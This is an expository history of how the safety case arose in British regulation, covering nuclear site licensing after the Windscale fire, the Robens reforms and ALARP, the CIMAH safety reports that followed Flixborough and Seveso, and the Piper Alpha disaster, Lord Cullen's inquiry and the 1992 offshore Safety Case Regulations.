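# Origins of the safety case in British safety regulation

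## Nuclear licences and chemical plant safety reports, 1957 to 1984

A safety case is a document in which an operator sets out the argument and evidence that its installation or activity is acceptably safe. A regulator then judges whether the argument holds. British law came to require safety cases from nuclear sites, offshore oil and gas platforms and railways. From 1984 it also required a similar document, the safety report, from onshore chemical sites. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites today, define a safety case similarly. Their guide, *Safety cases*, defines the term as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety", and uses it to cover all the documents behind that argument.

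In the early 1990s, for example, Nuclear Electric, which operated the Trawsfynydd nuclear power station in Wales, had to show that the steel pressure vessels of its reactors were still sound after years of neutron irradiation. According to the *United Kingdom's National Report on Compliance with the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1998) by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, the company relied on the cautious original design, a pressure test from the start of the vessels' life, inspection results, the ability to detect leaks, and knowledge of how irradiation makes steel brittle. The inspectors did not have to prove the vessels unsafe to reject the case. They rejected it because they thought the company had extrapolated from too few material tests, and that the strengths elsewhere in the argument did not make up for this. Nuclear Electric judged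 that more test data would cost too much, and in July 1993 it announced that the station would close.

### Prescriptive and goal-setting rules

Safety rules can be prescriptive or goal-setting. A prescriptive rule requires the operator to use specific equipment or follow a specific procedure, while a goal-setting rule states the required result and leaves the means to the operator. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a paper by a safety official in the Australian government, gives an example of each from British factory law. The prescriptive example, from the Power Press Regulations 1965, barred anyone from using a press after its tools had been set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The goal-setting example, from the Factories Act 1961, required that "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", which left employers to work out which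 parts were dangerous and what sort of guard would be secure.

The fencing duty that Parliament restated in 1961 came from a law of the early 1900s, so goal-setting regulation predates the safety case by decades. The safety case added a duty for the operator to explain in writing, usually before starting work, why the means it has chosen are good enough.

Prescriptive regulation also had successes. Many people credited the power press rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, although Wilkinson doubts that anyone did the research to isolate the cause, and believes the rules would have achieved less without active inspectors enforcing them. Such rules suit familiar machines that injure people in known ways, but nobody in the 1950s had that kind of experience with civil nuclear reactors.

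### Windscale and the site licence

On 10 October 1957 a serious fire developed in the core of a reactor at Windscale Works, in north-west England. The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, the public body that ran the site, used the reactor to make plutonium. The fire released significant quantities of radioactive material over two days. A committee of inquiry under Sir William Penney began sitting a week later. Over nine days it interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits for its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

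Four months after the Windscale fire, the government announced that it would license and inspect reactors. The fire probably made the licensing bill urgent, but the spread of reactors to new owners determined what it contained. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International credits the fire with both the first licensing Act and the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which was set up to enforce it. The timing fits, but the ministers who took the bill through Parliament gave other reasons. According to Hansard (1958), the official record of Parliament, the Minister of Power, Lord Mills, opened the Lords debate in November 1958 by pointing to the nuclear power stations under construction for the electricity boards and to a private research reactor at Aldermaston that had just started up. He mentioned Windscale by name once, to note that claims from the accident had come to less than £100,000.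 In the Commons three months later, according to Hansard (1959), the Paymaster-General, Reginald Maudling, argued that existing planning and atomic energy law could not give "regular and definite assurance" that owners would build and run reactors to the highest standards.

The Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959 barred anyone from building or operating a reactor on a site without a licence from the Minister, who could attach safety conditions on matters from design and siting to maintenance. Parliament did not write the technical requirements itself. Sir Frank Soskice, who replied for the opposition, expected the conditions to become comprehensive in time, and doubted whether anyone yet knew enough to foresee all the risks.

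The Atomic Energy Authority needed no licence, so the licensing Act did not cover Windscale itself. Ministers defended the exemption by arguing that the Authority's work was mainly experimental, and that inspectors could not supervise it without knowing as much as its own scientists. The Authority also had an absolute duty, under an Act of 1954, to prevent injury from radioactivity. Fuel processing came under the licensing law at the start of the 1970s, but the government did not end the Authority's exemption until the 1990s.

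### The 1965 date

The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* (1965), as Parliament passed it, does not contain the phrase "safety case" or oblige an applicant to submit a written argument for safety. Section 1 requires a licence, section 4 lets the Minister attach such conditions as seem "necessary or desirable in the interests of safety", and section 24 gives inspectors the power to enter sites and demand information and documents. Writers often date the safety case to 1965, and the Act is the obvious candidate for the origin they have in mind. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), for example, write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Britain first introduced the safety case formally, for the nuclear industry, in that year.

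The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 kept the existing system of control. It consolidated the 1959 Act with an amending Act passed earlier in 1965, which dealt with international conventions on liability for nuclear damage. When a minister introduced the amending bill, he reminded the House that the 1959 Act had already imposed safety control (Hansard, 1964).

The duty to write a safety case came through the licence conditions, as Wilkinson also notes. In ONR's current numbering, condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, condition 14 requires arrangements for producing safety cases, and condition 15 requires arrangements for reviewing them periodically. HSE's *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions* explains that these belong to a standard set that HSE developed and attached to every licence. Most conditions in the set are goal-setting, meaning that the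 licensee must devise adequate arrangements for some matter, and breach of a condition is an offence. Periodic reviews go back to the ageing Magnox stations, Britain's first generation of power reactors. By 1980 their operators plainly meant to run them past the expected 20 to 25 years, and Bradwell went through the first review in 1987.

HSE did not exist in 1965, and the notes to the amended text of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* trace HSE's licensing powers to a 1974 instrument, so its standard licence conditions cannot be older than the mid-1970s. An individual licence from the 1960s may well have included similar conditions, since section 4 allowed the Minister to impose them, but the Act did not require him to.

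The practice of settling the safety argument on paper before construction arose partly from a dispute over the steam generators at Hartlepool nuclear power station. Chief inspector Laurence Williams later recalled, at a conference covered by Nuclear Engineering International, that the inspectorate stopped work on the reactors in the early 1970s because one inspector was unhappy with the steam generators' design. Redesign and modification took nearly 18 months and cost the Central Electricity Generating Board, the national utility, a great deal of money. The pre-construction safety report came out of the board's fear that inspectors would make such demands again with a station half built. The operator had its own reason to want such a report, because it could settle disagreements with the regulator while changes were still cheap.

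The term "safety case" came later still, at least in Parliament. In 1975 the energy minister Alex Eadie said that the generating boards must submit "detailed evidence" to obtain site licences at Sizewell and Torness (Hansard, 1975), and three days later he used the phrase "necessary information" (Hansard, 1975). On 14 December 1979 Norman Lamont, an energy minister in the next government, told the House that the board would have to submit "a safety case" to the inspectorate with any application to build a pressurised water reactor (Hansard, 1979). Renée Short, the MP who had asked the question, also used the phrase, so it was probably current by then, and engineers may have used it among themselves for years.

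In the same year the inspectorate produced its first safety assessment principles for reactors, to guide its own staff in judging operators' submissions. *Background to and experience using the NII's new safety assessment principles* (Trimble, 2008), an account by one of the inspectors, stresses that the inspectorate does not specify what a safety case should contain. Operators develop their own criteria, and may depart from the approach inspectors expect if they can demonstrate an equivalent result. Nuclear licensing thus dates from 1959, the pre-construction report from the early 1970s and the term "safety case" from 1979 at the latest, and 1965 is not the date of any of them.

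### Robens and "reasonably practicable"

Britain also overhauled the rest of its workplace law during these years. Lord Robens chaired an inquiry into health and safety at work, which reported in 1972. Unusually for this history, the inquiry was a planned review rather than a response to a disaster. Parliament then passed the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which created the Health and Safety Commission and HSE as its operating arm.

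Wilkinson finds two principles behind their approach. The first is that those who create risks, above all employers, are responsible for controlling them, so regulations should set goals and leave the solutions to employers. His reason is that a regulator cannot be on site all the time and only the operator knows the plant in depth. The second is that precautions should match the risk. Sections 2 and 3 of the Act require employers to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", the health, safety and welfare of their employees, and to protect other people from risk to the same standard. Regulators also call this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator must reduce a risk unless the cost of doing so is out of proportion to the benefit, so employers must be ready to spend more on greater risks.

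Under section 40 of the Act, an employer on trial for breaching a duty to do what is reasonably practicable must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. Applicants for a nuclear site licence bear a similar burden. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they must demonstrate that they have gone "as far as is reasonably practicable", and the onus to do better always stays with them.

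Suppose a plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 10 people. Over 20 years, that amounts to 0.2 expected deaths (10 × 1/1,000 × 20). A new relief system would halve the chance, averting 0.1 expected deaths. If the operator values each death averted at £2 million, the system is worth £200,000.

- At a price of £100,000 the operator must install it.
- At £300,000 the cost exceeds the benefit but is hardly out of proportion to it, and an operator who refused would struggle to defend the decision.
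- At £20 million, a hundred times the benefit, the operator could reasonably decline.

Whatever the relief system costs, the operator has to produce the calculation and justify its figures. Trimble points out that ALARP involves more than weighing cost against benefit, and that relevant good practice usually matters more. If comparable plants already have the relief system, the operator will find it hard to argue that its own plant does not need one.

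### Flixborough, Seveso and the safety report

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough, in Lincolnshire. The company had removed a damaged reactor from a row of six and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. The official inquiry concluded that this pipe had given way. Tonnes of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 28 people and injured 36 on the site, and another 53 casualties were recorded outside it. Wilkinson attributes the accident to "a poorly executed process modification". It happened two months before the 1974 Act received Royal Assent, although Wilkinson places it shortly after the creation of HSE.

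Rules about standard equipment offer little protection against a change that a company improvises on its own plant, so someone has to assess what could go wrong with that change at that plant. After Flixborough, HSE set up a panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, to study how to control sites where a single accident could kill many people. In the first of its three reports, in 1976, the committee proposed a strategy of identification, prevention and control, and mitigation.

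Identification required the operator to recognise that its site could cause a major accident, and then notify the authorities. For prevention and control, the operator had to assess its own processes, work out the hazards and risks, and use the results to choose its precautions. Mitigation covered the accidents that happened anyway. Planners would keep vulnerable populations away from hazardous sites, the site and the area around it would have emergency plans, and the public would know about the hazards and what to do in an emergency.

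The government intended to back the strategy with regulations of its own, but after an accident in Italy it regulated under a European directive instead. In July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, north of Milan, released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic compound, over the surrounding area. The European Community responded with a directive on major accident hazards, which became known as the Seveso Directive. According to Wilkinson, British ideas that began with Flixborough had a significant influence on it. Britain met its obligations under the directive through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984, or CIMAH.

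Under CIMAH, manufacturers had to prepare a written safety report with details of:

- the dangerous substances on the site
- the installation itself
- the management system
- the potential for major accidents
- the measures to prevent and control such accidents and to minimise their effects.

Flixborough is a good argument for including the management system alongside the chemicals and equipment. The pipe failed after the company had made a badly executed change to its plant. A report that covered only the hardware would have left out how the company decided on and checked such changes.

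Wilkinson calls the CIMAH regulations "a new and radical approach" for their time, because manufacturers had to assess the risks and controls at their own sites. He traces that requirement directly to Robens. The government amended CIMAH in 1987, after the Bhopal disaster in India, and again in 1988, after a fire at a Sandoz warehouse in Switzerland. The regime was still lighter than nuclear licensing, because a chemical manufacturer did not need a site licence or the regulator's formal acceptance of its report. CIMAH also did not cover the offshore oil and gas industry.

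## The Piper Alpha disaster and Lord Cullen's report, 1988 to 1990

Offshore oil and gas had its own safety law, which also began with an accident. In 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem collapsed in the North Sea. The official report of 1967 found that the government's only sanction against an operator that neglected safety procedures was to revoke its licence. In *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996), the Scottish judge Lord Cullen traces the first framework of offshore safety law to that finding.

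The Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971 provided the framework for offshore safety regulation. Barrell (1992), the first head of HSE's offshore division, writes in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that the Act created the post of offshore installation manager, with powers similar to those of a ship's master. Detailed regulations followed on operational safety, emergency procedures, and the construction and survey of installations. The same regulations applied to every installation, and the Department of Energy enforced them by inspection. The energy minister Peter Morrison explained in Hansard (1988) that no inspector was responsible for a particular installation. Inspectors from different disciplines visited each one, and the department did not send their reports to outside agencies.

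A committee under J. H. Burgoyne reviewed these arrangements in 1980. According to Hansard (1990), the opposition's energy spokesman, Frank Dobson, told the Commons that Burgoyne had recommended goal-setting rules and a single government agency for offshore safety, and had warned against delay. Dobson accused the government of doing virtually nothing about it for eight years. The Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, replied that most of the committee had wanted safety to stay with the Department of Energy, and that the government had followed its advice. His reply is a fair answer on who should regulate, but it does not explain why the department kept its detailed rules.

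### The night of 6 July 1988

Piper Alpha stood about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. Its operator, Occidental, started producing oil there in 1976 and gas for export two years later. In *Piper Alpha*, Macleod and Richardson (2018) describe the gas plant as an afterthought. Occidental put it beside the control room and underneath the accommodation, and did not properly revisit a safety design based on fire as the worst case. *Dialogue* (2018), a magazine from Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, adds that the firewalls were not strong enough to withstand a gas explosion.

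As the gas cooled, a light liquid called condensate, mostly propane, separated from it. One of two pumps, A and B, injected the condensate into the oil export pipeline while the other stood by. On 6 July pump A was out of service for maintenance that had not yet started. Under a separate permit, workers had removed the pump's pressure relief valve and closed the opening with a metal plate, or blind flange. Nobody tested the flange for leaks.

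Macleod and Richardson give these approximate times for what followed:

- **21.45:** Pump B stopped and the operators could not restart it. They apparently tried to bring pump A back into service, not knowing that its relief valve was missing.
- **22.00:** Condensate leaked from the blind flange and exploded. The explosion wrecked the control room and started an oil fire in the next module.
- **22.20:** The gas pipeline from the Tartan platform ruptured in the fire and released about three tonnes of gas a second.
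- **22.50:** A second gas pipeline ruptured. The explosion destroyed a fast rescue craft, killing two of its three crew and six men whom they had just pulled from the sea.
- **23.20:** The gas pipeline to the Claymore platform ruptured. By then the structure was collapsing, and the main accommodation block slid into the sea.

The disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on the platform and two rescuers, 167 in all. At least 81 men were sheltering in the accommodation block, and smoke killed most of those who died that night. The survivors climbed down ropes and hoses or jumped, some from the helicopter deck more than 50 metres above the water.

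### What the inquiry found

The government appointed Lord Cullen a week after the disaster to hold a public inquiry, which sat for 180 days. Most of the physical evidence lay on the seabed and no senior manager from the platform had survived, so he could only give the most probable explanation of the first leak, which he pieced together from witnesses. He thought as little as 30 kg of condensate might have caused the first explosion.

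The evidence about Occidental's management was much firmer. A permit to work authorises a job in writing and is meant to keep it from conflicting with other work on the plant. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Building Process Safety Culture* (2005), which contains a condensed version of Cullen's findings, explains that the permits for pump A and its relief valve did not refer to each other. The supervisor suspended the valve permit at the end of his shift without telling the operators how far the job had got, and nobody mentioned it at the handover. Even a careful operator might have missed the suspended permit, because the safety office filed such permits by trade rather than location.

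Cullen found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that people did not comply with it, that Occidental did not train them to use it, and that no one monitored it. Managers heard of no problems and assumed there were none, although an accident that killed a rigger on the platform in September 1987 had exposed faults in both the permits and the handovers. Occidental was prosecuted and fined over that accident but made no real improvement to the permit system.

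The Tartan and Claymore platforms made the fire worse by continuing to pump oil, Tartan until about 22.40 and Claymore until about 23.00. Some of the oil flowed back onto Piper Alpha and fed the fire underneath the gas pipelines. The managers of the two platforms knew that Piper Alpha was in trouble but not how badly, and they waited for instructions that could not come because the explosion had cut off communications. According to Vielvoye's (1990) long account of the findings in the Oil & Gas Journal, Cullen considered both managers ill prepared for an emergency on Piper Alpha.

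About a year earlier, Occidental had received an engineering report warning that a large gas fire involving those pipelines could seriously endanger an evacuation. Management considered such a fire unlikely and relied on the existing protective systems. But the exposed sections of pipe had no fire protection, and the pipelines held so much gas that emptying them would have taken days.

The evacuation plan depended on helicopters, and smoke covered the helicopter deck within about a minute. Many of the crew went to the accommodation, as they had been trained to do, and waited. Cullen found that nobody made a systematic attempt to lead them out, and thought an order to escape by any available means might have saved many of them. Occidental should have held evacuation drills every week, but in one six-month period it recorded only 13. Some survivors had never learned where the life rafts were.

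Department of Energy inspectors had visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, only weeks before the disaster. Cullen called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". They had missed defects that were easy to find. He partly blamed persistent staff shortages and poor guidance. Dobson told the Commons that the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Cullen doubted that more inspectors would have been enough, because he questioned whether this type of inspection could ever show how well an operator managed safety.

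Wakeham softened Cullen's criticism when he told MPs that Cullen "did not question the effectiveness of the inspection in its own terms". That claim is hard to reconcile with Cullen's own words. Wakeham's statement that inspectors had concentrated too much on hardware and too little on management was better supported.

### The fire pumps and the deluge nozzles

Piper Alpha had a deluge system to spray seawater over a fire, but it delivered no water on the night of 6 July. Occidental switched the fire pumps from automatic to manual whenever divers were in the sea, in case the intakes sucked a diver in. Diving was so common that the pumps were on manual most of the time, and that night smoke and flames kept the crew from reaching them to start them. Other operators switched their pumps to manual only while divers were close to the intakes, and an audit in 1983 had recommended that Occidental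 end its practice of doing so for all diving.

Cullen found that scale would in any case have blocked a substantial number of the spray nozzles. Occidental had known about the problem since 1984. When it tested the nozzles in May 1988, about half of those in the module where the fire later burned most severely were blocked. Work to replace the pipes was behind schedule.

Dmitri Zotov, in a paper for air accident investigators, blames the blockages on a regulation that required water spray over the whole production deck. The pumps could lift only a limited amount of water to that height, so Occidental had to spread it thinly through fine nozzles, which clogged. Inspectors reported the blocked nozzles and Occidental cleared them, but others had clogged by the next inspection. According to Zotov, only a few areas of the deck needed drenching, and if Occidental had been free to choose them, it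 could have fitted larger, clog-free nozzles and put more water where a fire might burn.

It is a good example of how a uniform rule could defeat its own purpose, but only part of it matches Cullen's findings. The nozzles were certainly blocked, but neither Vielvoye's account of the report nor the Center for Chemical Process Safety's summary connects the blockage with the coverage rule, and both point to pipework that Occidental had been slow to replace. Zotov also thinks an effective deluge could have stopped the fire at the start. Macleod and Richardson think water alone would not have put out the oil fires, although it might have cooled the gas pipelines enough to prevent or delay the first rupture.

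### Cullen's argument for the safety case

Cullen thought that many of the existing regulations were too restrictive, because they imposed solutions where they should have set objectives, and that technology had overtaken some of them. Official guidance was supposed to be more flexible, but people read it in ways that discouraged alternatives. As a result, a company might put compliance ahead of safety and reject a better design because it did not fit the rules.

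In his 1996 lecture, Cullen contrasted two kinds of accident. In 1862 a broken engine beam blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery in Northumberland, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later a new law required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. A specific rule suited this case because every mine needed a second way out. But major accidents such as the Flixborough explosion usually happen when several factors coincide, and the same combination is unlikely to recur, so a rule aimed at the last accident may do little to prevent the next. Cullen concluded that the law should require operators to search systematically for hazards and control them.

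He called this search a formal safety assessment. The operator would identify the major hazards on its installation, assess them, and show that it had provided suitable controls. It would present the results in a safety case and update the case regularly and after any significant change. Adding the gas plant to Piper Alpha was such a change. A proper assessment would have had to consider what an explosion there would do to the control room next door and the men sleeping above, and whether helicopters could still land.

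Cullen also wanted the safety case to cover the company's safety management system, because assessment alone would not have been enough. Occidental's managers had already read one warning about a gas fire and discounted it. The system had to set out the company's objectives, how it would achieve them, the standards it had to meet and how it would check that it met them. The company would audit the system. The regulator would review a selection of those audits, carry out more where necessary, and check the system's results through regular inspections.

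The Labour MP Marjorie Mowlam reminded Wakeham that an audit had already criticised the practice of leaving the fire pumps in manual mode, and asked how anyone would know that the new audits would work. Wakeham answered that every safety case would have to include arrangements for auditing and that the regulator would make sure the audits took place. This did not fully answer her question, because Occidental had been audited and had ignored the result.

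Cullen also took evidence on Norway, where the regulator had already moved towards relying on operators' own checks. Industriminne Draugen's *Offshore safety in Norway to 1990* (2018) explains that the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate developed a principle called internal control after the blowout on the Bravo platform, in the Norwegian sector of the North Sea. Operators had to carry out safety checks and follow them up, and the regulator supervised their systems of control instead of inspecting directly.

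In paragraph 17.35 of his report, Cullen said that an operator should carry out a formal safety assessment mainly to satisfy itself that its operations are safe, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator. Barrell's practical reason is that only the operator can develop an effective safety management system and make it work. A company that wrote its safety case mainly for an inspector could also fall back into treating approval as the aim, a habit that worried Cullen.

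### The recommendations

Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first was that regulations should require the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations, as Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, recall. Several others determined what the safety case had to do:

- **Recommendations 2 and 4** made it a demonstration of safety. The operator had to show that its safety management system was adequate, that it had identified and controlled the major hazards, and that it had minimised the exposure of people on board to accidents. It also had to provide a temporary refuge and the means of evacuation, escape and rescue.
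- **Recommendations 8 and 9** required the regulator's acceptance as well as a submission. A new installation could not start operating until the regulator had accepted its safety case. Operators of existing installations had to submit theirs as soon as practicable.

CIMAH had no formal acceptance step, although HSE could demand more information from a manufacturer. In 1979 the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards had argued against strongly interventionist licensing, saying that it tended to shift responsibility from the operator to the regulator. Cullen thought the particular hazards offshore justified formal acceptance. Barrell defended the idea to an industry that was not wholly convinced, pointing out that offshore workers were isolated and that an accident could escalate around them very quickly.

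Cullen wanted the main regulations to state objectives, with non-mandatory guidance, but he kept detailed rules where he thought them necessary. For example, lifeboats had to have room for 150% of the people on board. He gave operators more discretion over subsea isolation valves, which can cut off the gas in a pipeline before it reaches the platform. Some in the industry had expected him to require the valves on most pipelines, but he asked operators to show that they had made adequate provision against the hazards of their pipelines. He also recommended research to make the valves cheaper and more reliable.

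Cullen also recommended a single regulator for all aspects of offshore safety, and on balance preferred a separate division of HSE with its own specialist inspectors. According to Wakeham, Cullen had found no evidence that the Department of Energy put production before safety. Wakeham said responsibility was moving to HSE because, since 1980, the industry had become more complex and HSE had become better able to regulate it.

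Cullen's recommendations on the workforce satisfied the government more than the opposition. He wanted the regulator, operators and contractors to encourage workers to take part in safety, and supervisors to involve their teams in it every day. He also wanted the law to protect safety representatives from victimisation. Labour MPs wanted trade unions to appoint the representatives, as unions could onshore, and some said that oil companies blacklisted workers who raised safety concerns.

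According to Hansard (1991), Cullen thought that union appointment "could be of some benefit". But relatively few offshore workers belonged to a union, and he feared the change would leave many without a representative. He preferred to keep the 1989 regulations, under which the whole workforce elected representatives, and to review them after two years.

### Acceptance by industry and government

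The companies that would have to write the safety cases welcomed the report. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* (1990), the United Kingdom Offshore Operators Association had proposed a single regulator and formal safety assessments to the inquiry. Operators could benefit from goal-setting rules, but they also expected to spend heavily on refuges and evacuation arrangements. The association estimated that its members would have spent £750 million on safety measures between the disaster and the end of 1990.

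Wakeham published the report on 12 November 1990 and accepted all 106 recommendations the same day. The department's director of safety wrote to the industry at once about the recommendations that called for immediate action. The government had already made regulations requiring companies to install emergency shutdown valves close to sea level, where they could cut off a pipeline below the fire. Dobson wanted Occidental prosecuted over the disaster, and Wakeham sent the report to the Lord Advocate, who was responsible for that decision in Scotland.

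HSE took over offshore safety at the beginning of April 1991 and set up an Offshore Safety Division under Tony Barrell, formerly HSE's director of technology. The division started with about 100 staff and had 226 a year later, 108 of them inspectors. The government planned to raise its annual budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95.

For the first year HSE enforced the offshore law as an agent of the Employment Department. In March 1992 the Offshore Safety Act gave HSE its own enforcement powers. The Act also brought the existing offshore legislation within the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, so that ministers could replace the detailed rules of the 1970s with goal-setting regulations. A second Act, passed that month, protected offshore safety representatives from dismissal or other penalties for doing their job.

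## The 1992 offshore regulations and their first results

Ministers made *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1992) on 16 November 1992, two years after Cullen's report. Most of them came into force on 31 May 1993. Ministers replaced them in 2005 and replaced that second set in 2015. The 1992 regulations required the operator of a fixed installation, such as a production platform, or the owner of a mobile installation, such as a drilling rig, to submit a safety case to HSE.

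Companies had until 30 November 1993 to submit cases for existing installations. After 30 November 1995 it would be illegal to operate any installation without an accepted case. Barrell explained in Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* that HSE needed the two years between these dates to assess the cases, and that this was not a grace period for late submissions.

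Most companies used nearly all the time they had. Knott (1993), in *Experiences of U.K. safety changes*, reported on 20 September that HSE had received cases for less than a quarter of the 200 or more installations. HSE received all 216 cases by the deadline, so more than 160 must have arrived that autumn.

A new fixed installation needed one safety case for its design and another for its operation. Companies also had to prepare a case before they abandoned a fixed installation, or before two installations, such as a platform and a drilling rig alongside it, worked together in a way that could endanger people on either.

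### What a safety case had to demonstrate

Regulation 8 dealt with the management of health and safety and the control of major accident hazards. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), a company had to show that it had adequate systems for managing health and safety as the law required, and that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risks to people from major accidents to the lowest reasonably practicable level. Barrell adds that the company had to arrange for its safety management system to be audited independently of line managers, and that the auditors should question the company's standards as well as its performance against them.

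Regulation 2 of the Safety Case Regulations defined a major accident as any of the following:

- a fire, explosion or release of a dangerous substance that killed or seriously injured someone
- major damage to the structure or its plant, or any loss of stability
- a helicopter colliding with the installation
- certain diving accidents, such as the failure of a life support system
- any other event arising from work that killed or seriously injured five or more people.

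Pape, who headed HSE's safety analysis branch for the offshore industry, illustrated the last item in *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* with the example of a crane dropping its load on a group of workers. Pape stressed that accidents to fewer people still mattered. Most of them came under the safety management system, which had to cover everyday work as well as disasters.

Regulation 9 also required the operator or owner to keep the safety case up to date. Companies sent major revisions to HSE for acceptance and expected to resubmit their cases every three years. Mansfield (1992) notes that the onshore CIMAH regulations were less specific about updating.

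Regulation 10 required the operator or owner to ensure that people followed the health and safety procedures described in a safety case once HSE had accepted it. An operator that let people ignore its permit procedure, as Occidental had on Piper Alpha, would now commit an offence if its safety case described that procedure.

The Safety Case Regulations allowed a company two defences. It could prove that following a procedure in its safety case would not have been in the best interests of people's safety and that there was no time to revise the case. An operator could use this defence if, for example, its crew abandoned a written evacuation plan because smoke had covered the helicopter deck. Alternatively, the company could prove that someone else had failed in their legal duty to co-operate, and that the company had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

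### Acceptance

HSE accepted a safety case by notifying the company that it was "satisfied with the case for health and safety made out" in the document. HSE was judging the company's argument and did not certify that the installation was safe. Pape emphasised that acceptance did not reduce the operator's responsibility for safety. He expected assessors to look into the studies behind a safety case and sometimes to visit the installation.

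Some companies objected that formal acceptance went further than CIMAH. Barrell replied that a CIMAH report only had to give certain information, while an offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the arrangements were adequate. He thought it would be inconsistent to require a demonstration and then not decide whether it had succeeded.

HSE assessors usually raised a concern informally before putting it in writing as an Issue Note. A Level 1 note meant the company had to resolve the issue before HSE could accept the case, and a Level 2 note meant the issue might prevent acceptance. If HSE's Offshore Safety Division rejected a case, the company could ask the members of the Executive to review the decision. No case had reached that point by the end of March 1995.

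### Quantified risk assessment and the temporary refuge

The Regulations defined quantified risk assessment (QRA) as identifying hazards and evaluating their risks with calculations "based upon the frequency and magnitude of hazardous events". In the simplest version, the analyst calculates the expected number of deaths per year from each hazard and adds them up to get the installation's potential loss of life.

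Pape did not expect companies to calculate a complete set of risk figures for every hazard. QRA was slow and imprecise, and established engineering standards would sometimes work better. HSE still wanted companies to use QRA wherever that was reasonably practicable, and to set their own criteria for judging the results.

The temporary refuge was the exception, because Cullen had specifically recommended QRA for it and HSE proposed an initial standard. The refuge, usually the accommodation block or a strengthened part of it, had to protect people while they gathered, found out what was happening, decided whether to leave and prepared to do so. HSE also counted the routes into the refuge and from there to the helicopter deck and lifeboats as part of the system.

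Under the draft guidance of February 1992, the refuge was to fail less than once in 1,000 years within its stated endurance time, which had to be at least one hour. The refuge failed if conditions inside became deadly before people had time to complete all these steps. The company had to count fires and explosions that were more severe than the refuge was designed to withstand, as well as those it should have withstood but did not, for example because a ventilation intake failed to close.

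Whether a refuge meets the benchmark can depend heavily on how reliable the analyst assumes one piece of equipment to be. Suppose a platform has a serious fire once in 200 years and its ventilation intake fails to close one time in 20. Smoke would then fill the refuge once in 4,000 years. If fires too large for the refuge happen once in 2,000 years, the total is 0.00075 failures a year (0.00025 + 0.0005), which meets the benchmark. If the intake instead fails one time in five, the total doubles to 0.0015, which does not.

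The benchmark was not especially demanding on its own. If 200 refuges in British waters had each only just met it, one would have failed about every five years. HSE therefore also required companies to reduce the risk further wherever reasonably practicable.

HSE received more than 100 responses to its draft. Some supported the refuge standard, but others called it inflexible and too closely tied to large platforms like Piper Alpha. Some also complained that HSE relied too much on QRA and said too little about its limitations. Barrell agreed that small, mobile and normally unmanned installations might need different arrangements, and promised to be responsive to a company that made a convincing case for its own arrangements. But he refused to give up minimum standards, because Cullen had wanted them to be tough enough to pressure companies to improve.

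The final Regulations required the safety case for a working platform or rig to state performance standards and to support its demonstration with "suitable and sufficient" QRA. That phrase was imprecise, and in 1995 HSE was still asking industry bodies to produce guidance on how much QRA a drilling rig needed.

### Preparing the cases at BP

BP started work well before the Regulations existed. Cullen had asked operators to carry out four safety studies at once, which became known as the "forthwith" studies. They covered:

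- the risk of fire
- smoke and gas entering the places where people would shelter
- the emergency systems
- evacuation, escape and rescue.

Wendes's *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment* describes how BP carried out formal safety assessments for installations ranging from oil platforms with 200 people to small gas platforms that were normally unmanned. BP should logically have finished the fire study first, because the evacuation study depended on its results. But the evacuation studies were due within about a year, which left roughly eight months to complete them for 25 installations. BP therefore did much of the work in parallel and relied on engineering judgement and readily available models of fires and explosions.

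The whole industry was looking for the same few experts. BP set up a central team, which peaked at about 30 full-time staff in 1991, and used it to run the fire and evacuation studies because specialists in those subjects were especially scarce. When the draft guidance called for much more QRA than BP had expected, the company decided it needed four consulting firms working at once. The work cost several million pounds in 1990/91 alone.

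BP's engineers did not yet trust the available methods for calculating how smoke would move into a refuge, when heat would make it uninhabitable, or how people would behave. The draft guidance called for a precise-looking failure rate when the engineers could not rigorously calculate the effect of smoke, the main cause of death on Piper Alpha.

Wendes worried that risk figures "can look very imposing, comprehensive and authoritative", and that people would quickly forget the assumptions behind them. He was comfortable using QRA to compare two possible improvements, because the comparison did not need very accurate figures, but he was less comfortable using it to decide whether a risk was tolerable. BP refused to use "black box" software, which would have produced results without helping its engineers understand the hazards.

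HSE shared some of these concerns. Pape wanted companies to state their assumptions and to err on the side of pessimism. He also pointed out that failure rates for equipment reflect average human performance and may miss rare but serious violations of the rules.

Wendes admits that BP found it hard to write its safety cases mainly for its own benefit, as Cullen had wanted, because it kept having to guess what the regulator would want.

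### HSE's interim evaluation

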